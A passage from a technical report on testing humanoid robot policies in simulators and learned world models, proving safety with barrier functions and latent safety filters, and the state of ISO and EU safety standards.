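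| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz | 96% success; number of trials undisclosed | Not given | VLA for arms and hands, with a second model tracking the work |
| Atlas, Hyundai | Planned | None yet | RL in the lower layer |

None of these accounts identifies a visual world model as the controller, so the evidence for using one in workplaces still comes from laboratory tests.

Companies could produce better reliability data with very little extra work. Figure's 90,000 parts amount to about 30,000 cycles, enough to measure a 99% success rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. A buyer with a similar job could test a claim of 99.9% in about 70 hours, or seven shifts, if the robot made no mistakes. Showing that the robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours would take 300 shifts with one robot, or 30 shifts with ten robots, so a buyer should ask for the fall records of the supplier's whole fleet.

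## Testing a policy in a simulator or a learned world model

Showing that a robot rarely falls can take thousands of hours of real trials, and the result applies to only one version of the policy. A single training run can produce dozens of versions, and 1X says fully testing one humanoid policy in varied homes takes days to weeks. Some tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot, such as checking whether it will shut a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. Developers therefore do much of their testing on a computer, where the policy acts on simulated camera images.

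Testing a policy in a simulator or a learned world model can get three things right. It can rank policies correctly, which is enough for choosing the version to try on the robot. It can predict the success rate, which a buyer needs to know. It can also reproduce rare failures, which matter most for safety.

Doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee doing well at the others. Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on the real robot, but 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in a simulator. The simulator ranks them correctly but underestimates every success rate by 60 percentage points. If a robot falls once in 1,000 attempts, a simulator in which it never falls is off by only 0.1 percentage points but is useless for studying falls.

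Researchers usually report two measures. The Pearson correlation r equals 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, as they do in this example. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrongᵢⱼ

Here R is a policy's real success rate, and wrongᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If the simulator swapped the 80% and 90% policies, the MMRV would be (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. A simulator can score perfectly on both measures and still give the wrong success rates.

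### Physics simulators and scanned rooms

A physics simulator computes the arm's motion from the commands and the equations of physics. But an engineer has to supply the shape, mass, friction and appearance of everything the robot touches. Making the images realistic enough for a camera-based policy can take months.

A learned video simulator takes the current camera images and a list of robot actions and predicts the images that would follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next actions, and the loop repeats. An engineer can add an object to the scene just by editing the first image. But the simulator doesn't guarantee that the hand in the video will move where the actions would send the real hand.

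A middle option is to rebuild a real room from images and put it inside a physics simulator. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a two-to-five-minute video of the room. Gaussian splatting converts the video into many small coloured discs, which let a computer draw the room from any angle. The software also extracts solid surfaces for the contact calculations. This processing takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card. A separate generative model makes the movable objects from photographs.

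Jain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real success rates for policies on a Franka arm. Openly available video models estimated performance less well because they reproduced physical interactions poorly. The team got its best results by first training the policies briefly on simulated demonstrations. This helps a policy handle the rendered images, but the tested policy then differs slightly from the one that will run on the robot.

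A scan also doesn't measure weight or friction, and a cupboard door in the scanned background won't open unless someone models it separately. For soft objects, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) combines a phone scan of the workspace with deformable models that engineers fit to the objects' real behaviour.

Newer software needs fewer photographs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a model unrelated to the humanoid robot of the same name, can often rebuild a scene from two or three images, and it generates whatever they don't show. This is useful for making many plausible test rooms, but risky for testing a robot in one particular room, because the generated part might include the shelf edge that the robot has to reach past. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a validated measure of whether a reconstruction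 is good enough for comparing policies.

### 1X's world model as an evaluator

In June 2025 1X published a study of a learned simulator for its humanoids. The simulator is called 1XWM, like the company's 2026 policy, but does a different job. It takes a few frames of real video and an exact sequence of robot commands, then predicts a four-second clip. It also predicts a state value, a number that estimates how well the attempt is going. In training, the last frame of a successful attempt had a value of +1 and the last frame of a failed one had a value of −1, with the values of earlier frames discounted.

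1X measured how often the model correctly predicted whether an attempt would succeed. On a task of moving objects between shelves, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding nearly seven times as much data from a different task raised this to 71%.

The most useful data came from policies' own attempts, especially the failures. Without failures in its training data, the model made predictions that were too optimistic. In its videos, objects shifted into easier positions and grippers grasped things that were out of reach. Failures staged by operators had obvious patterns, so they didn't help the model identify failures that were harder to detect. 1X gives no figures for this comparison, but the finding makes sense, since a model trained on few failed grasps has little basis for predicting them.

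1X then compared the model's scores with double-blind trials on EVE, another of its robots. Versions with clearly higher predicted scores usually did better in the trials too, though often by a different margin. The company calls the correlation high but shows it in charts, without a coefficient.

1X also says that a model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. This is plausible with enough runs. If the model is wrong equally often about successes and failures, a policy with real success rate p gets a predicted rate of

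0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The 15-point gap therefore shrinks to 6 points, and finding the better policy 90% of the time takes about 230 simulated runs of each.

But the calculation assumes that the model's error rates are the same for both policies. Suppose the policies really succeed 65% and 50% of the time, and the model scores 30% of each policy's successes as failures. If it also scores 30% of the better policy's failures as successes, but 45% of the worse policy's, the worse policy will have the higher expected score, 57.5% against 56%. More runs would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

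1X also reports that the model had difficulty with objects missing from its training data, and that when the robot walked, small errors in the position of its lower body added up with each step. These errors make the model a poor test of balance. For now, a physics simulator is better for testing the layer that keeps the robot upright, while scanned rooms and video models are more useful for testing the layer that chooses what the hands do.

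### Does the video follow the actions?

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues ran the same actions from the same starting state in a learned model and in RoboTwin's physics simulator. They then measured how far the hands in the predicted video strayed from the correct path. The error combined position and rotation, expressed as a distance. A video with a blurred, broken or missing arm received a fixed penalty of 300 millimetres.

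Some of the actions came from successful demonstrations. The others were demonstrated actions replayed from a different starting state, slightly altered demonstrations, actions chosen by a trained policy, or samples from all the actions the arms could feasibly perform. For six models trained only on demonstrations, the error including penalties was 22 to 48 millimetres higher on these other actions than on the successful demonstrations. This is a serious weakness in a test environment, because a policy that is about to fail is probably doing something that no demonstrator did.

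The team also tried nine ways of supplying the actions to one video generator, the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, and trained all nine versions on the same mixture of demonstrated and unusual actions. The last three versions in the table receive the actions as pictures, with the hands' intended path drawn in each camera view.

| How the actions enter the network | Path error (mm) | Error with penalties (mm) | Extra computing (trillion operations) |
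|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the image features | 32.0 | 40.3 | 0.04 |
| Mixed into the signal for the noise level | 33.0 | 38.9 | 4.93 |
| Used to rescale and shift features in every block | 13.7 | 17.6 | 0.09 |
| Through a separate attention branch | 30.2 | 35.4 | 0.82 |
| Through attention shared with the video | 33.2 | 37.0 | 1.27 |
| As an extra frame of latents | 23.9 | 29.7 | 69.39 |
| Path pictures as extra image channels | 34.2 | 37.9 | under 0.01 |
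| Path pictures added in selected blocks | 33.8 | 41.3 | 7.61 |
| Path pictures as extra video | 31.8 | 39.2 | 520.90 |

Rescaling the features in every block was clearly the most accurate method at all four stages of training that the team checked. Surprisingly, showing the network where the hands should go gave no advantage. For every version, between 96% and 99% of the videos passed the visual checks for broken images, so those checks would hardly have separated the best method from the worst.

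Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *GigaWorld-1* from a much larger collection. They took 324,000 short simulated segments from entries to a public competition, joined them into complete episodes, and had people compare these with real runs. How faithfully a simulation followed the actions over a long episode mattered more for judging policies than how realistic it looked over a short one.

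Chen and colleagues built a model called WorldSync from the best method, broader training data and two extra training objectives. They compared it with Ctrl-World, an existing model that they trained on demonstrations alone, instead of training policies with all nine versions.

Their first attempt at training a policy on imagined runs from Ctrl-World lowered its success rate at rotating a QR code from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. Chen and colleagues examined failures of this kind and found a clip in which the robot lifted a cup and emptied it, although the same actions in the physics simulator left the cup where it was. Training on such clips teaches a policy to choose actions that don't work.

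They then kept only the imagined runs that showed progress and in which the motion matched the actions. Out of 3,000 runs in the first round, 553 from WorldSync and 452 from Ctrl-World passed this filter. On four real tasks with 25 trials each, policies trained with WorldSync succeeded in 78 of 100 trials, compared with 61 for Ctrl-World and 59 before the extra training. If the two models were equally useful, a gap that large would arise only about 1% of the time. But WorldSync was also trained on broader data, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the way the actions enter the network.

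### Rankings are easier than failures

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tests a learned simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. Google DeepMind researchers adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict four camera views from a robot's planned poses. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the resulting eight-second videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

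They also edited the starting images to see what would make the best policy fail. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance the most, a changed background less, and extra toys on the table the least.

In other edited scenes, Choromanski and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. They recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. Looking for hazards is probably the best current use of a video simulator, because a single confirmed hazard is useful even if the simulator's success rates are wrong. But the published examples don't show how many hazards the model missed.

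Other models have the opposite problem and make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both of the models it tested. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model showed completed tasks after failed grasps, and its success rates were off by 12.9 points on average. Further training on the effects of different actions reduced the average error to 7.1 points. Since some models make tasks too hard and others make them too easy, no standard correction will work for all of them.

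Published correlations can be very high. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's own undirected play, reports 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but that test gave the model the first image and each policy's action sequence from a matched run. The policies apparently never had to react to predicted images, so the model's errors couldn't affect their actions.

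In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in which the policies reacted to the predicted images. For five policies on RoboTwin tasks, success rates in the best of seven world models had a correlation of 0.60 with those in the physics simulator. A second run of the physics simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with the first, so chance explains little of the shortfall. No model's correlation exceeded 0.10 for the stage of a task at which each policy tends to fail, compared with 0.90 for the second simulator run.

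The models also missed the conditions that turn success into failure. In the physics simulator, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was rotated another 20 degrees. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, the models understated the change in 95% of comparisons. A developer relying on them would think the policy tolerates changes far better than it does.

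The same benchmark includes 400 runs of a real G1 humanoid sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. The six models tested on these tasks produced estimates of how often each type of failure occurred that were off by 9 to 24 percentage points on average, and the most accurate model for sweeping wasn't the most accurate for collecting clothes.

### Shared mistakes and exploited errors

A simulated score is the real success rate plus an error, so choosing the policy with the highest score favours policies with large positive errors. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that each have a real success rate of 60%, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average.

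Training in the simulator makes this worse, because the policy can learn behaviour that increases the error. If objects in the predicted video jump into the gripper from 3 centimetres away, training a policy to maximise predicted success does not reward it for closing the last 3 centimetres. Physics simulators have the same problem, as in the earlier example of the G1's failed high jumps.

Another problem is that a policy and a simulator built from the same video generator may share its errors. WorldSync and the Fast-WAM policy both start from Wan2.2. The six simulators that Chen and colleagues tested included LingBot-VA, a world-action model that can also control a robot. If the generator has learned that cardboard boxes are light, the policy may push a heavy box too gently and the simulator may show it sliding anyway, so the test would miss the failure.

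Suppose a policy fails in 20% of real runs, and a simulator reproduces 70% of those failures without adding any of its own. The policy then succeeds in 86% of simulated runs, compared with 80% of real ones. If half of the real failures come from a mistake that the policy and simulator share, and the simulator reproduces none of those but still 70% of the rest, the simulated success rate rises to 93%. Agreement between the policy and the simulator is therefore weak evidence that the policy will work on the real robot when both learned from the same source.

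None of these studies measures how large this effect is. A team could measure it by building a policy and a simulator from each of two generators, testing both policies in both simulators, and checking whether each simulator overrates the policy that shares its generator. Training the simulator on the robot's real failures should reduce the effect, since it gives the simulator information that the shared generator lacked.

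### Checking the simulator with real trials

The most direct check is to run the same policy from the same starting positions in the simulator and on the robot. These paired trials can also correct the simulated success rate:

corrected rate = simulated rate over all runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs, and the team repeats 50 randomly chosen runs on the robot. In those 50, the policy succeeds 41 times in simulation and 33 times on the robot, a difference of 16 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected success rate of 64%.

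The simulator helps more when it predicts the outcomes of individual runs more accurately. If its results differ from the robot's on 10 of the 50 real runs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 6.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the real runs alone, so the 1,000 simulated runs add almost nothing. If the results differ on only two, the standard error falls to about 3 points, which would take around 240 real runs without the simulator.

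The team should keep the paired trials out of the simulator's training data and collect new ones whenever the policy changes substantially. A simulator that was accurate for an earlier policy may be inaccurate for a new one, particularly if the new policy was trained inside it. If the simulated score rises between versions while the real score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the simulator's errors. Fifty trials will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, so a simulator is more useful for finding possible rare failures to test on the robot than for showing that none exist.

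## Proving and enforcing safety

Someone who calls a humanoid safe may be relying on a theorem, a test record or a safety argument. A theorem shows that a mathematical model of the robot never enters certain states, such as those in which it touches a person. A test record gives a statistical bound for the real machine, such as less than one fall per 1,000 hours. A safety argument lists the ways a particular robot could hurt someone in a particular workplace and gives evidence that the protection against each one works.

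Safety theorems, test records and safety arguments are easy to confuse. A theorem may no longer apply if oil spills on the floor, and tests done with a robot's old gripper are weak evidence about its safety with a new one. A safety argument can use both, but it also needs evidence about the emergency stop and the layout of the room.

### Proofs about balance

To prove that a controller brings a robot to rest, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function. This is a number V that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the controller runs. The energy of a marble rolling around a bowl behaves the same way. Friction keeps reducing it, so the marble has to end up at the bottom.

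The capture point, which moves according to ξ̇ = ω (ξ − p), gives a small example. Suppose the robot should stand with its capture point over its ankles, at ξ = 0, and the controller always sets the centre of pressure p to 1.3ξ. Then

ξ̇ = −0.3 ω ξ, and for V = ξ², V̇ = −0.6 ω V

V always falls, and with ω = 3.3 per second the error halves about every 0.7 seconds. If the toes are 12 centimetres ahead of the ankles, the rule works for capture points up to 9.2 centimetres ahead. From there to 12 centimetres, the robot can still recover by pressing on its toes. The capture points inside the foot's outline therefore form an invariant set, meaning that a robot whose capture point starts inside the outline can keep it there. Once the capture point passes the toes, the theorem no longer applies and the robot has to step.

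MPC needs a further proof, because there may be no plan that satisfies all the constraints. An MPC is recursively feasible if having a solution now guarantees that it will have one at the next update. *MPC for Humanoid Gait Generation* (2019) proves this for a walking controller, provided that the controller has a long enough preview and makes a good enough assumption about the motion after its horizon. Faster robots and robots with smaller feet need a longer preview. In simulation, a version that cut the motion off at the horizon reached a state with no valid plan. *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) presents a recursively feasible planner for footsteps among obstacles.

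The 2019 proof is about the linear inverted pendulum, so it doesn't show that the real joints can carry out the plan. It also may not cover the unfinished solutions that many fast controllers execute.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. The engineer defines a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

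ḣ ≥ −α h

where α is a positive number. In other words, the margin may not fall faster than α times its current value. If α is 2 per second, a margin of 1 metre may shrink at up to 2 metres per second, but a margin of 10 centimetres may shrink at only 0.2. The margin can never drop below its starting value times e^(−αt), which is always positive, so the robot stays in the safe set.

Engineers usually enforce the condition with a safety filter. Given a proposed command u_d, the filter finds the command u that minimises ‖u − u_d‖² while satisfying the condition. A safe command passes through unchanged. The filter works the same way whether the proposal came from an MPC, a person with a joystick or a neural network.

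Choosing h takes some care, because the robot has to be physically able to obey. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a person 1 metre away, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If h is just the distance and α is 1.5, the robot satisfies the condition at this moment. To keep satisfying it, the robot would have to brake at 2.25 metres per second squared, which it can't do. A better margin subtracts the braking distance:

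h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the person, v the speed and a the strongest available braking. Full braking keeps this h constant, so the robot can always meet the filter's condition. In the example, h is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 metres. With α at 1 per second, the filter would immediately require braking of at least 1.4 metres per second squared, while with α at 4 per second it would let the robot keep its speed for the moment.

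The guarantee depends on the model being correct, so the brakes must deliver 2 metres per second squared on this floor. The computer must have the correct distance and speed, and the force must be available when the filter commands it. The basic theorem also assumes that the filter acts continuously and without delay.

### Stopping in front of a person

Delay can use up the whole margin in this example:

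| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Space left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0.56 m | 0.44 m |
| 0.14 s | 0.21 m | 0.56 m | 0.23 m |
| 0.29 s | 0.44 m | 0.56 m | None |
| 0.8 s | 1.2 m | 0.56 m | Hits the person before braking |

DreamZero updates every 0.14 seconds, and its worst-case delay is 0.29 seconds once computing time is included. In 2025, Atlas's visual policy made a new prediction every 0.8 seconds. A policy that slow can't be relied on to stop the robot for a person, however well it recognises people.

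The person may also be moving. The robot takes 0.89 seconds to stop, including a delay of 0.14 seconds, and someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 0.89 metres in that time. The robot would have to react when the person was still about 1.7 metres away.

These figures suit a robot on wheels. A biped has more trouble stopping because braking at 2 metres per second squared requires its centre of pressure to be about 18 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. That is beyond the toes, so the robot has to step forward.

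Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the stop command arrives when its centre of mass is directly above its supporting ankle. The capture point is then 45 centimetres ahead. The robot presses on its toes, and 0.2 seconds later its other foot lands 60 centimetres ahead, which is as far as the leg can reach. By then the capture point is 77 centimetres ahead, 5 centimetres beyond the new toes, so the robot needs another step. If that step takes 0.3 seconds, the centre of mass comes to rest about 85 centimetres from where the stop began. The robot also covers 21 centimetres during a delay of 0.14 seconds, so it travels far enough to reach the person.

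Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on when in the step the stop command arrives. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore define a state's stoppability as the probability that a fixed fallback controller can bring the robot from that state to a stable stance without a fall or a forbidden collision. Calculating this exactly for a whole humanoid is impractical, so they put a simulated Unitree G1 into states from the real robot's logs, triggered the fallback, and trained a network to predict whether it would work. Most states were easy to stop from, so they concentrated later simulations on those where the network made the largest errors.

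On the real G1, the network can trigger a stop when the predicted probability falls below a threshold, before the robot reaches a state it can't stop from. This probability seems very useful to monitor. But the prediction comes from simulations of one known task and environment, so it is only statistical evidence, and the robot could still fall.

### From the model to the real humanoid

No theorem covers a real humanoid directly, so a proof's usefulness depends largely on how much model error it can tolerate. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the barrier condition that allows for disturbances of limited size. The robot may cross the safety boundary slightly, but the theorem limits how far.

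Suppose imperfect joint tracking lets a hand approach an obstacle up to 5 centimetres per second faster than commanded. If α is 5 per second, the margin can fall 0.05/5 = 0.01 metres below zero. An engineer can compensate by drawing the boundary 1 centimetre further from the obstacle.

Lee and colleagues put this filter between two layers of a whole-body controller. The upper layer proposes joint velocities, the filter adjusts them to respect joint limits and avoid collisions, and the lower layer finds torques that produce the motion while keeping the feet from slipping. They tested it on a real humanoid during walking, teleoperation and balancing on one leg. This is probably about as close as current work comes to a guarantee for a real humanoid. But the filter is designed for an assumed maximum disturbance, and a hard shove may exceed it. The barriers also limit only where the body's parts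 go, so they don't prove that the robot will stay upright.

*Can I join you?* (2026) uses barrier functions to keep humanoids apart as they rearrange themselves in a group. It models each robot as a point with momentum on the floor and holds each acceleration constant until the next update. The paper calls its filter "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior", even though the filter's limits are strict.

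*CBF-RL* (2025) uses a control barrier function during training. It filters the policy's actions in simulation and rewards the policy for safe ones, and the humanoid then climbs stairs without a filter running on the robot. This may let the policy find better movements than a permanent filter would, but safety is no longer guaranteed because nothing on the robot checks the commands.

### Why camera-based policies resist proof

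A barrier function needs a margin that a computer can calculate, such as a distance or a joint angle. There is no obvious formula for calculating the distance to a spill from a camera image. Listing every image that shows a spill is also infeasible, since even a 64-by-64-pixel image contains 12,288 colour values.

Large networks are also hard to check. Verification software can sometimes prove that a small network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. The computation required grows quickly with network size, and DreamZero has 14 billion parameters. Engineers would also have to define the range of inputs. A range such as "every pixel changes by at most 1%" is easy to define, but it leaves out larger changes, such as a child walking into the room.

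Developers can instead run a failure detector, which monitors the robot and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An alarm helps only if it comes early enough and the robot has a suitable response. An arm on a table can often just hold still, but a humanoid in the middle of a step needs a fallback that works from that state.

### Safety filters in a world model's feature space

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that both detects danger and chooses a response. They first train a world model to predict how camera features change with the robot's actions. People label images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table, and a classifier learns to give a score ℓ that is negative for failures. The computer then learns a value V for each set of features z:

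V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the world model's prediction of the features after action a. V is the worst score the robot will reach if it always takes the safest action. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

This detects trouble earlier than the classifier does. In one simulated test, an arm knocked over two blocks. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, as they began to tip. While the robot is operating, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted V is too low, the filter substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

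The team first checked the method on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the true answer. Out of 250 difficult starting positions, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240, and a similar filter that knew the car's exact position kept it safe in 246.

A real Franka arm then lifted an open bag of Skittles, using a world model trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations of spilling. A deliberately poor policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single Skittle. A good policy did equally well with and without the filter.

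The filter also worked when the team changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the new bags as bags but predicted that they would move like the old ones. They say the method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value can all be wrong.

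### When the world model is wrong

A filter of this kind can approve a dangerous action because the world model predicts a harmless result. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a certain obstacle. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the obstacle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place.

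They address this by training several small networks to make the same prediction. If the networks disagree strongly, the filter treats the situation as a failure to avoid. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original feature-space filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
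| With the disagreement check | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Disagreement between networks is an imperfect warning, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery region and moves 50% faster than in training. The networks kept agreeing until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the cameras then show. If recent predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of possible next features and judges the action by the worst of them. In 480 runs, a real Franka arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, this filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card, roughly twice as long as the others.

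The method's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter accounts for, not how often the tomato misses the bin. With the settings from the hardware test, it gives at least 75% confidence that the error exceeds the range in no more than 45% of time steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a 10-second run, the allowance raises the limit to about 56%. This limit is far too loose to support a safety case, and Cao and Bansal say the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

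### What a conformal bound promises

The theorem uses conformal calibration, a way of setting thresholds from held-out examples. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it more directly, to the chance that a filter accepts an unsafe action.

Suppose a team has 999 recorded actions that it knows to be unsafe, and the filter gives each one a danger score. If the filter refuses every action that scores at or above the tenth-lowest of these scores, a new unsafe action has at most a 1% chance of getting through. This holds even if the scoring network is bad, although the filter will then refuse many safe actions too. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unsafe examples, and a 0.1% limit at least 999.

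For the bound to hold, the new unsafe action has to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mixture of situations. Examples from one warehouse don't support the bound in another. The 1% is also an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set can give a filter that misses more than 1% of unsafe actions.

If a policy proposes six unsafe actions an hour, a filter that misses 1% of them still lets one through about every 17 hours. And the bound on missed actions keeps the robot safe only if the backup action is safe whenever the filter rejects the policy's action. For a humanoid, that again depends on whether it can stop.

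Better features can make a filter less cautious without weakening the bound. A world model may give a safe scene and a dangerous one the same features because the difference didn't matter for prediction. The filter then has to accept both or refuse both. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated navigation task. The filter that used a separate image encoder trained only on those labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

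### Are only model-based systems verifiable?

It is too simple to say, as engineers sometimes do, that model-based systems can be verified and learned ones can't, although the proofs above make this look reasonable.

A model-based controller still has to find out where things are. In the braking example with a delay of 0.14 seconds, the robot stops 23 centimetres short of the person. If its vision system overestimates the distance by 30 centimetres, the robot hits the person even though every step of the proof is correct. On most modern robots a neural network handles vision, so the whole system is at least as hard to verify as that network.

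A learned policy can run inside a filter that engineers understand well. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes ConstrainedMimic, which enforces limits around pretrained motion-tracking policies on a real G1, so nobody has to verify the policies themselves. But ConstrainedMimic must be given the shape of its surroundings in advance, and its developers left onboard perception for later. The electrical-switching project takes its constraints from a depth camera on the robot. It has to exempt the switch that the operator selects, since the robot is supposed to touch it.

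How well safety can be verified depends more on the hazard than on the type of controller. Joint sensors measure joint angles directly, so a filter can enforce joint limits around almost any policy. A robot can be proven to keep away from people only to the extent that it can reliably detect them. For spills, the evidence is currently only statistical, whether an MPC or a world-action model controls the robot carrying the bag.

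Safety filters are harder to use when the robot must also keep its balance. A filter that suddenly holds back an arm changes the robot's momentum, and a learned balance policy may never have been trained with such interruptions. A team that adds a filter should therefore train the policy with the filter running, or at least test it that way.

### A stop that nobody can certify

Engineers already have a well-developed way to argue that a factory machine is safe. They rate each protective function by how often it would fail dangerously. The highest rating in the standard ISO 13849-1, performance level e, requires less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

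Engineers calculate a rate that low from data on the components, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults the system detects, because testing a robot can't establish it. By the rule of three described earlier, a test would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, and Agility Robotics reports 65,000 hours for its whole Digit fleet.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this method to a G1 at Siemens. The robot moved small cubes in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anything crossing its beams, guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop.

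Everything up to the stop command can reach the highest safety rating. In a Siemens reference example with similar equipment, the steps of detecting the event and deciding to stop have a combined dangerous failure rate of about one in 170 million hours. An ordinary machine would then cut the power, using switches with a known failure rate. A walking humanoid falls over without power, so the G1 has to stay powered and balance itself to a standstill, which depends on software running on a computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because the usual standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it is switched off.

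The gap affects both MPC and RL. A proof about the balance controller would help, but the computer, sensors and motors would also need known failure rates. For now, the strongest safety argument probably relies on keeping people far enough away that even a fall can't hurt them. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres away if it topples, and farther if it keeps moving while trying to stop.

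Agility is trying to remove the barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the new Digit 5 detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot falls a much shorter distance if it loses power. The article gives no failure rate for this function and notes that legged robots are still a bigger risk near people than wheeled ones.

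### Standards and law

No finished international safety standard specifically covers robots that balance. The main one in preparation is ISO 25785-1, whose draft title refers to "dynamically stable" robots. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, open for comment by committee members. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows a parallel European project began in January 2026.

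| Rule | Status | Evidence it requires | Limits for humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published in February 2025 | Safe design, measures that reduce each risk, and instructions for use | Assumes that a stopped robot is safe without power |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Not final; the draft covers all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Industrial sites only, and not robots that a person steers |
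| IEEE humanoid work | Framework | None that a manufacturer can certify against yet | Still at an early stage |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, technical file and declaration of conformity; outside assessment for some learned safety functions | Unclear which learned balance controllers count |

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as "an incomplete machine", because the hazards also depend on its tools and surroundings (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished application. A certificate for the robot alone therefore does not show that the workplace is safe. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports that both parts are now European standards too.

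IEEE, the engineers' professional body, is at an earlier stage. More than 60 IEEE experts have contributed to the organization's framework for humanoid standards, according to humanoidliability.pages.dev, an undated website. Another working group, HRI4Humanoids, is collecting expert advice for standards on how humanoids should behave around people, including how close they come and how they use touch and gaze.

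China may move faster, with a draft government plan to write at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some for testing and safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with much less work on standards or cybersecurity.

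The EU regulation will probably have the most immediate effect, because it is law. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and adds a stricter category for machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". An independent body must assess such machinery before it goes on sale. It is debatable whether the category covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

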